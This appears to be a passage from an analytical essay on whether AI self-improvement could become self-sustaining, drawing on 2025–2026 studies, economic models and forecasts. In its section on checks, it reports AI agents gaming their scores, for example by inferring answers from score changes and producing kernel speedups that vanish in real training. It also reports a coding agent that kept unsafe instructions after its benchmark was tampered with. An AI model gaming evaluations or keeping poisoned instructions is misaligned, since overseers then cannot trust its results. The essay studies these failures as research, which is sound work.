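2. Let each improver work on its own copy of the system, with the same budget and on tasks separate from those used to revise the improver.
3. Measure the gains with an evaluation that neither improver can change.
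4. Report the cost of making the revised improver separately.

The revised improver passes if its copy gains more. Passing once would not show that the feedback condition holds, since later gains could still shrink.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call an ignition test. Weco's hand-built agent had proposed all the rewrites during the eight-day run. For the test, they put the best agent from the first half of that run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the hand-built one. Each agent made three 50-step runs from the same starting point. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the hand-built one, but three runs each are too few to show a real difference, and more would have cost too much.

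*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a more positive result. A revised improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original, when both started from the same system and had the same budget. So an AI system can become better at improving another system, at least in this setting.

The gains still shrank quickly. By the fifth round, they had fallen from 7.2 points per round to 1.4 with the revised improver, and from 4.9 to 0.7 with the original. On average, each round with the revised improver added a little under 60 percent as much as the one before. If that continued, all the rounds after the fifth would together add only about two points. Points may become harder to gain near the top of a benchmark, so improvement in the underlying ability might have slowed less than the scores did. But the result looks much more like fading feedback than self-sustaining feedback.

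The highest-scoring version may also not be the best one to build on. *What Improves, Who Drives It* cites work on the Huxley Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. That work found that an agent's current score can fail to match how productive its descendants are. A loop that always keeps the highest scorer could therefore discard the agent that would have produced the best descendants.

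### How the check goes wrong

Reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score's designers wanted, is as old as self-improving software. In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb. Huxiu reports that one of these rules earned a nearly perfect usefulness score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something. The agents in the weak-to-strong project did much the same thing 45 years later when they worked out correct answers by watching their scores change.

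Better selection can reduce reward hacking, though probably not eliminate it. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up GPU kernels in an isolated test, then measured how much of the speedup remained when the kernels ran in real training programs. By this measure, reward hacking fell from 55 percent of cases with the starting agent to 32 percent with the final one, compared with 39 percent for the hand-built agent. AIDE² never selected directly for less reward hacking. Hidden scoring may have helped, but they could not determine which rewrites caused the drop. A rate of 32 percent is still far too high for an unsupervised system.

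A bad check can also do lasting damage. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with the benchmark that a self-modifying coding agent used to evaluate itself. The agent adopted unsafe instructions, and later versions kept them even after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark.

An evaluator needs to change as the agent it judges gets stronger, but its judgments can drift as it changes. Some recent methods let the evaluator and agent evolve together, and replace the evaluator only after checking the new one against a fixed set of known answers. This reduces the need for human labels, but someone still has to supply the known answers and make sure they continue to cover what the agent is doing.

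Training on output that nobody has checked causes a slower failure called model collapse. Suppose a pattern occurs in one text out of 1,000. If a model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains the pattern, in which case the successor can't learn it. Over several generations, rare knowledge disappears and the texts become more alike. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a very small share of such text can do harm. Checking can remove bad texts, but it can't bring back rare material that the model no longer produces.

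Good checks are expensive as well. Huxiu reports an estimate, known as the "RSI Tax", that verification makes up 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the cost of self-improvement. At those shares, an AI that could propose changes at no cost would get only 7 to 34 percent more rounds from the same budget.

The search for better agents can be made faster. ELITE, a method from November 2026, searches without running benchmark tests. It reads the code of several modified agents and combines compatible changes. It reached 85.6 percent on SWE-bench Pro, just below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7, in about a ninth of the time. Its developers still needed the benchmark to find out whether it had worked.

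### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues suspect that systems depend on outside checks because of a deeper limit. They propose that self-improvement can sustain itself only above an "introspection threshold", where a system can simulate its own operation, evaluate it and choose what to change. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-improving system needs an adequate description of itself to modify, just as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine needed one to copy.

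Their formal argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete source code. They use this to construct a program that simulates itself and can modify any part of itself. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given modification is an improvement. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because the models can monitor some of their own reasoning but lack complete access to their workings.

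The theorem shows that such a program can exist, but it does not show that self-improvement must fade without one. Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their view of current models does not follow from the theorem alone. Complete self-knowledge also may not be necessary, since AIDE² improved without any description of its models' weights, and people design better AI systems without understanding their own brains. The proof about modifications is a limited obstacle, because a lab only has to test the particular changes it is considering. Zhang and colleagues have better support for their observation that even the most sophisticated self-modifying agents still depend on benchmarks and criteria that people designed.

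### Is AI research as checkable as mathematics?

Teams of agents could write very long formal proofs because a proof checker confirmed every step. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research is similar enough to mathematics for AI to advance just as quickly there. He points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the main goal is understanding, but AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure whether a method works. Patel therefore thinks working through huge numbers of ideas would be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

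But a proof checker accepts no false proofs, however rare good ones are, while a training experiment always has some chance of error. The 5 percent error rate in the earlier example is close to what researchers often tolerate. At that rate, when only one idea in 100 is good, most of the ideas that pass will be bad. A lab can reduce the error by repeating its runs, but this uses experiment compute and will not reveal leaked test questions or an unfair comparison.

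Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on social media, objected that someone has to define a metric before AI can improve on it. In her view, turning a vague goal into a score that is hard to game is most of the work of building general AI.

Patel answers her in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says pre-training already has a good score, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For broader abilities, he suggests testing how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether AI trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that good methods tend to generalise. Researchers built the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both proved useful far more widely.

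The reply is persuasive for pre-training but weaker for the rest. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos, so the number of solved problems is evidently a poor guide to general ability. The Transformer and reasoning models are also examples picked in hindsight because they succeeded, and many other improvements to translation systems presumably helped only with translation.

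Wu also argued that good metrics depend on data and training environments, which AI would have to create. Patel replies by citing a study he funded, in which Princeton student Jerry Han compared training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers might be able to do it too. The finding also suggests that careful selection of synthetic text can prevent model collapse. But the study covered public pre-training datasets, while Wu's objection applies most strongly to reinforcement learning, where someone has to build both the tasks and the rules for scoring them.

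The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) was already more sceptical in October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large chip clusters within a few years, which would make experiments far easier, but he doubts that this will make models "dramatically different in nature". He could be right even if Patel is right about pre-training, because AI might rapidly improve models' scores on the measures companies already use while people still had to work out what else to measure.

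## Whether narrow AI researchers would be enough

An AI might get much better at the measurable parts of AI research without getting better at much else. Such a system could perhaps keep AI progress accelerating and still never lead to an AI that is good at most things people do.

An AI is "narrow" here if it does only a small range of tasks well, however skilled it is at them. A chess engine is narrow even though no human can beat it, while a mediocre office assistant can be fairly general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing all intelligent systems on a single scale, because excelling at one type of task does not guarantee ability at others. By the same reasoning, a system that fails at a seemingly obvious task may still have general intelligence, so only tests across many fields can show how general it is.

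### A specialist in machine learning

A hypothetical AI designs, runs and interprets machine-learning experiments better than the best human researchers, but it can't draft a usable contract, misreads common medical symptoms and is tiresome to talk to. It is also cheap, so a company runs 100,000 copies.

Knowing no law or medicine would hardly hinder these copies in starting a self-sustaining loop, but being bad at conversation might. Eth and Davidson note in their analysis for Forethought that OpenAI created ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations and giving it a convenient interface. A specialist that couldn't tell a helpful reply from a useless one would not have recognised this as progress. But ChatGPT's conversational skill did not obviously make it better at AI research, so a loop that only had to produce better AI researchers might not have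 needed it.

People could also do whatever the specialist can't, but self-sustaining progress would then require a higher r. If people's share of the work were a fifth, and the two kinds of work combined as in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, r would have to be above 1.25 instead of 1.

### The case for narrow researchers

As Patel argues, AI research is a small part of what people do, and many of its results can be measured. Eth and Davidson's calculations require only an AI that can replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. They call the researchers in their toy model "AGIs" (artificial general intelligences), but these AGIs only write papers about AI software, and the arithmetic would be the same if they knew nothing else.

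Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further and argued that no single system has to be able to do all the research. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Better AI comes from research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips.
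2. None of these tasks "requires universal competence", so a specialised AI service could take over each one.
3. If AI can automate any given set of human tasks, it can eventually automate all the tasks of AI research.
4. As services take over more tasks, the feedback loop gets tighter and progress speeds up.

In Drexler's account, the collection of services improves as a whole, without any agent having to rewrite itself. He thinks combining all the services into one agent would make the engineering harder without improving performance.

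He also addresses whether the loop would produce general intelligence, which he defines as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a collection of services that could build a translator, a legal adviser or an aircraft designer on request would be generally intelligent, even if the translator could only translate. The builder doesn't need the skills of the system it builds, just as engineers can create a translation system without speaking the languages.

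This is a good argument that self-improvement doesn't require a general agent, but a weaker one that narrow abilities are enough, because Drexler's services are broad when taken together. Some consult users, predict what people will approve of or supply expert knowledge of other fields. AI companies have also taken a different route since 2019. The models that now write most of their code can also answer questions about law and medicine, because developers trained them on text about nearly everything. It may be harder to build an excellent AI researcher that knows little else than one with broad knowledge.

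### Better algorithms and missing data

Even a very narrow AI researcher could produce a successor with broad abilities that it lacks itself. If it made training more efficient, the company could train a larger model on the same chips, and larger models often gain abilities nobody specifically aimed for. Eth and Davidson's example is GPT-3, which was essentially a larger GPT-2 but could also write code, translate and compose poetry.

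The new model would still need examples to learn from. Suppose a model needs 50,000 good examples to master a skill. Programming has millions, a rare type of legal dispute has 5,000, and calming a frightened patient has almost no recorded examples. An algorithm that learns ten times as efficiently would need only 5,000 examples, which is enough for the legal skill but still far more than exist for calming patients.

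Ord lists training data among the limits that could end an intelligence explosion early. Existing data lack much of what people know in many fields, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words or depends on context. He also shows that progress on a narrow measure could in principle become unlimited while a broader measure stayed finite. The narrow explosion would end with the problems in its own field solved. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, for example, better software only increases the number of researchers, so a narrow researcher would become a vast number of equally narrow ones.

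A company could collect the missing data. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where one central system could learn from millions of miles of driving a day. But this requires a large fleet on the road, and faster research would not by itself provide one. AI systems might therefore gain some kinds of competence years after the loop had started.

### What the specialist would miss

The opposite view is that the specialist could not do AI research well. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests that the missing piece may be the flexible reasoning that lets people apply what they learn in one field to another. AI research does draw on knowledge from other fields. Choosing mathematical texts for training requires knowing which are correct, and building training tasks in medicine requires knowing what good treatment looks like.

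The last parts of the job to be automated may also be the most general: managing people, judging whether a model is useful, and finding new data. For example, persuading a hospital to share its records requires understanding law, medicine and the managers' concerns. These tasks may take few working hours but still delay the rest of the work.

I find this is a better objection to the loop producing general intelligence than to the loop starting.

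An AI company's code, chips and past experiments already provide much of what an AI needs to get better at AI research, while a model needs hospital records to learn to practise medicine.

### Chollet on setting, Salvaggio on the "self"

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that what a mind can do depends on its body, its surroundings and the culture it learns from, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objected that the idea relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

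*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) answers this kind of objection by saying that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. Drexler cites Chollet's essay as an example of the scepticism that results from assuming an intelligence explosion must come from a self-improving agent.

Chollet's point about setting is also a weaker objection to a specialist AI than to a general one. A lab full of chips, code and experimental records is the ideal setting for a machine-learning researcher but a poor place to learn how to run a hospital. His later work gives some support to the case for specialists. As Ord summarises it, Chollet came to define intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently. By that definition, a specialist that invented more efficient learning methods would make its successors more intelligent before they had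 learned any law or medicine.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI systems that do research build other, better AI systems, from a "hard" form, in which an AI modifies itself and keeps its memories and goals. A narrow AI researcher would need only the easy form.

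In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the boundary matters because each loop improves only what its feedback covers. He draws on Chen's (2026) claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that every such loop depends on some signal that replaces human judgment. Code has a good signal, so models improve at code, but that doesn't mean they improve at everything else their own development requires.

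Salvaggio also worries that agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and he compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This could be a serious problem with 100,000 copies of one specialist, which would all have the same gaps in their knowledge. But it might be easy to fix, since assigning agents different directions worked in the weak-to-strong project.

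### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that does a narrow range of tasks, has improved the infrastructure it runs on. A user supplies a description of a problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes to the code. AlphaEvolve tests each new program, stores the best ones and uses them to prompt the next round.

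Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system discovered had been recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources for over a year. It also reports that the system made an important Gemini kernel 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so it had helped to shorten the training of its own successor.

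But the feedback was very weak. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an instantaneous version could have saved no more than that. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency roughly every six months. At that pace, a 1 percent saving equals less than three days of ordinary progress, and it would take about 70 such savings to halve the training time.

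By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next generation of AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a store of frequently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. The chip and cache results are useful, but they do not show that each improvement made the next one larger or easier to find.

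AlphaEvolve is also less narrow than it looks. It can work only on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, but general models write its code, and Google DeepMind expects it to improve as they do. People provide much of the other general ability it needs. A human programmer has to set up each problem, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which goals and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. So although AlphaEvolve is good evidence that narrow research can help a broad model, it is poor evidence that a narrow researcher could manage alone.

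### How to test whether narrow gains transfer

AlphaEvolve's search method has been useful in many fields. It reduced errors in a DNA-sequencing model by 30 percent, and it raised the share of power-grid problems for which another model found workable solutions from 14 to over 88 percent. These results do not show that progress in one field transfers to another, because each project had its own goal and evaluator, and progress on power grids did not improve DNA sequencing. The faster Gemini kernel is a better example of transfer, since it slightly reduced the time needed to train Gemini in every subject, including law and medicine.

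Other evidence is mixed. The AIDE² agent did well on an unfamiliar weather-forecasting benchmark, but strong general agents such as Opus 5 still performed close to chance when judging safety proposals.

A controlled experiment could separate the effects of better learning algorithms from those of better data. A lab would let an AI improve a training recipe using only results on machine-learning tasks as feedback. It would then train one model with the old recipe and one with the new, using the same broad collection of texts and the same number of chips, and compare them on law, medicine and conversation. Similar gains in all these fields would be strong evidence that better algorithms help in every domain. If the new model improved only at machine learning, the gains from a narrow AI researcher would probably stay within its specialty.

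The lab could repeat the comparison with most of the medical texts removed, to see how well improved learning makes up for the missing data. It could also have both models design the next recipe on equal budgets. If the new model was better at medicine but no better at designing recipes, that would show that narrow research can produce broader abilities without strengthening the self-improvement loop.

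## One decisive capability or a gradual blend

Each of the five candidate abilities leaves part of AI research undone. Progress may become self-sustaining once AI acquires one last missing ability. Or there may be no such decisive ability, and the feedback may strengthen gradually as AI takes over research tasks one after another.

On the single-threshold view, one missing ability holds back all the others. AI can speed up the rest of the work, but only until people are spending all their time on the part it can't do. When AI learns that part, the limit disappears. A researcher at a leading AI company, quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), took this position: "I do think there is a bootstrapping level." One of this researcher's key thresholds was a model's ability to evaluate its own answers, after which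 human time would no longer constrain progress.

On the gradual view, nothing special happens when AI learns any particular task. Another researcher at a leading company told the same interviewers that people treat self-improvement as "all or nothing" even though it is already happening in small ways.

Both sides can accept that feedback becomes self-sustaining at some point, since even a smoothly rising quantity such as Burtsev's R has to cross 1. They disagree about whether a single new ability would cause the crossing.

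### How far tasks can replace one another

Much of the dispute depends on whether a lab can make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, for example by running hundreds of automated tests instead of relying on one careful choice.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is zero if research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes. If σ is below one and AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people produce alone.

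| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 | 130,000 |

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, most of the gain comes from automating the last few. Automating the first 90 percent of tasks allows at most a tenfold gain, while automating the last 1 percent removes the limit. The last ability AI acquires will therefore look decisive partly because it came last. If AI had developed good research taste before it could program, people might now be calling programming the missing capability.

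A task that AI never learns matters much less if σ is higher. If people always had to do 5 percent of the work, output could reach at most 20 times the human level with fixed proportions, but about 2,200 times with σ at 0.61. In the second case, research could change radically long before that task limited it.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models the gradual view. The usual models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

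His model works as follows:

1. The number of human researchers is fixed, and so is the number of chips that run AI researchers. A stands for the level of AI technology.
2. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. When A rises by 1 percent, the share that only people can do shrinks by μ percent.
3. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent.
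4. The company divides its people and chips among the tasks to get as much research done as possible. Tasks can replace one another only partly, so σ is below one.
5. Research raises A. Doubling research less than doubles the pace if researchers duplicate each other's work, which an exponent λ captures, and further progress gets harder as A rises, at a rate β.

Progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

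- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- Capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns and the capability returns work like r, except that they measure doublings of efficiency and doublings of the ceiling in the table, respectively.

Neither kind of improvement can make up for a lack of the other. The next table shows research output for σ = 0.5, in multiples of what the human staff would produce alone.

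| AI labour, compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold gain in its efficiency adds only about a tenth to output, because people can't do the other half fast enough. If AI labour is only ten times that of the staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds almost nothing, because the company has to spread the same AI labour over more work.

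AI self-improvement can become self-sustaining without full automation. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the ceiling rises without limit as it shrinks. Whether improvement sustains itself depends on how fast that share shrinks, whatever its current size. With σ at 0.61, the share has to fall by at least 24 percent each time cumulative research effort doubles.

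This is a good argument that self-improvement can sustain itself without full automation. It is much weaker evidence that no single missing ability could prevent this, because Tadepalli assumes that people's share of the work shrinks smoothly. If AI made no progress on choosing research problems, for example, the share would stop shrinking and the capability condition would eventually fail.

### What the estimates show

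Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. His central estimates are that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year and that staff at leading labs grows about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency estimates he combines differ widely, with one implying an improvement of about 9 percent a year and another more than a tripling.

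Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more compute. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

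Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37 percent, only the capability condition held, so insufficient efficiency prevented an explosion. The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The capability estimate is based on little data. Only 15 of the tasks he used took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. If he had fitted his curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 30 percent of the remaining work. The capability returns would then be about 1.4, or about 0.5 if tasks also had to be combined in fixed proportions.

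Task length may also be a poor guide to what AI can take over. According to Tadepalli's curve, people would do only about 6 percent of research work at a horizon of 27 hours. Yet in August, AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. The estimate of returns uses growth rates, so an error in the level does not necessarily undermine it. But people probably still do many tasks for reasons other than the tasks' length.

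Even so, the result challenges all five candidates. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, so the obstacle may be the cost of running AI researchers rather than a missing capability. In the model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than learning all the other inputs together.

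The model leaves out experiment compute and does not cover a fully automated lab. It also does not treat superhuman research taste as a special case, so an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

### Feedback without a new ability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, is less specific about tasks. In its model, better algorithms affect further research directly, by making new ideas easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more useful to researchers. Progress accelerates if, through both effects combined, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent.

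Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 percent and the indirect effect is 0.5. The total is 0.9, so growth slows. If researchers learn to get more out of the same AI and the indirect effect rises to 0.7, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up, even if the AI hasn't learned to do anything new.

Two of the paper's authors say in a July note for METR (2026) that the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data or compute and skills that help with only some algorithms. They find none of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

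Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe how AI self-improvement could fizzle. They compare AI to a robot that picks apples up to a certain height. A lab that gets such a robot will have an excellent harvest at first, but it will need a taller robot once the low branches are bare. A burst of progress could therefore come from AI clearing a backlog of easy improvements.

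Money can also produce an acceleration that looks like feedback between AI and research. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model. Growth in chips does not count towards self-sustaining progress, but at a real company the revenue loop and the research loop operate together.

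### Whether experiments would hold everything up

If AI researchers became abundant, they might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace experiment compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. If compute per researcher hardly changed, labs probably need both in fairly fixed proportions.

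They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make an explosion possible if the returns to research were high enough. But frontier models grew much larger over the period, so a realistic experiment came to need more compute. When they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab had enough compute to run, the elasticity was −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

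The second result would count strongly against an explosion driven by software alone. Extra AI researchers would soon add nothing, and progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible.

The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one. The two sources probably define research compute differently, but a 27-fold gap is hard to ignore. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio also changed over time, the estimate based on frontier experiments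 could be badly wrong.

Chan and colleagues, including Tom Davidson of Forethought, reply that experiments may not need to grow with frontier models, because further research might improve predictions from small training runs.

This reply works only if AI's predictions from small experiments keep improving. A lab that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this only speeds up progress and does not change whether an explosion is possible. The ability to learn from small experiments is part of research taste, so a severe compute bottleneck would strengthen the case that taste is the missing ability.

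Whitfill and Wu's analysis begins with an AI that can fully replace human researchers. Whitfill has said that substantial self-improvement might well happen before AI reaches that point, and he considers this an important open question.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. No AI had yet fully automated research, so these estimates were the first strong evidence of how much partial automation could speed up progress.

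Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the report, gave the most dramatic interpretation of it. She estimates a tenfold uplift in research labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

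In her square-root model, doubling the pace of software progress again would take four times the present uplift, or an uplift of about 40 times, and more as the easier ideas ran out. Reported uplift rose from about 4 times in March to 12 in October, but these figures come from two different informal surveys. A year of faster progress suggests that the uplift has been growing, but it does not show that the uplift is growing fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

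The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest AI progress, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

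Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent. They tried several methods of forecasting a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
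| Trend in how much each capability point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own figures. And the full model gives a later date when its runs must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

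The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier work did, largely because it predicted less acceleration before full automation. The November estimate suggests that this was a mistake and shows how much such forecasts can change in a year. In February, a simpler model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, had put 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032.

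Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the updates were in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He does not expect self-improvement to start at any one moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point after which progress clearly feeds on itself.

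Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. His main objection, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. He calculates that experiment compute at twice its usual trend alone could have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks this sort of increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

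He also doubts the reported uplift. He calculates that if AI really made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, enough to speed up overall progress by 10 to 12 percent. He expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the comparison leaves out that benefit.

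His point about experiment compute is the stronger one. AI may have caused the extra spending by making researchers more productive, but acceleration that depends on a growing supply of chips is not self-sustaining. His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has recently caught up in public models, although its reported research automation looks more modest than Anthropic's. This is suggestive, but outsiders can't compare the companies' unreleased models.

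### Where AI researchers disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more of the research. Most of those at leading companies thought incremental improvements would be enough to follow this path, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

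Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, meaning picking out the good ideas from the many that are easy to generate. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and only a few matter a lot, while models tend to learn what is typical. A start-up founder suggested that uneven models would get stuck wherever they were weak, and that self-improvement would become more likely as their abilities evened out. This is close to the single-threshold view, except that any ability could be the weak point.

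Participants raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Sixteen participants expressed some technical scepticism about explosive growth, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Both participants quoted earlier as disagreeing about a "bootstrapping level" worked at leading AI companies, so the dispute over thresholds is not simply between industry and academia.

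Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the numbers are weak evidence about researchers in general. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. Some sceptics may have changed their minds since then, particularly those who doubted that AI could work for long without help.

### Does early acceleration count against a single threshold?

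Progress at Anthropic sped up recently while AI was still weak at choosing research problems. If AI caused most of that acceleration, the simplest version of the single-threshold view is wrong, because in that version little changes until AI acquires the missing ability.

A more careful version is still defensible, because automating some tasks can speed up research even if others set a firm limit. A supporter would expect a large acceleration, followed by a plateau that lasts until AI learns the remaining tasks.

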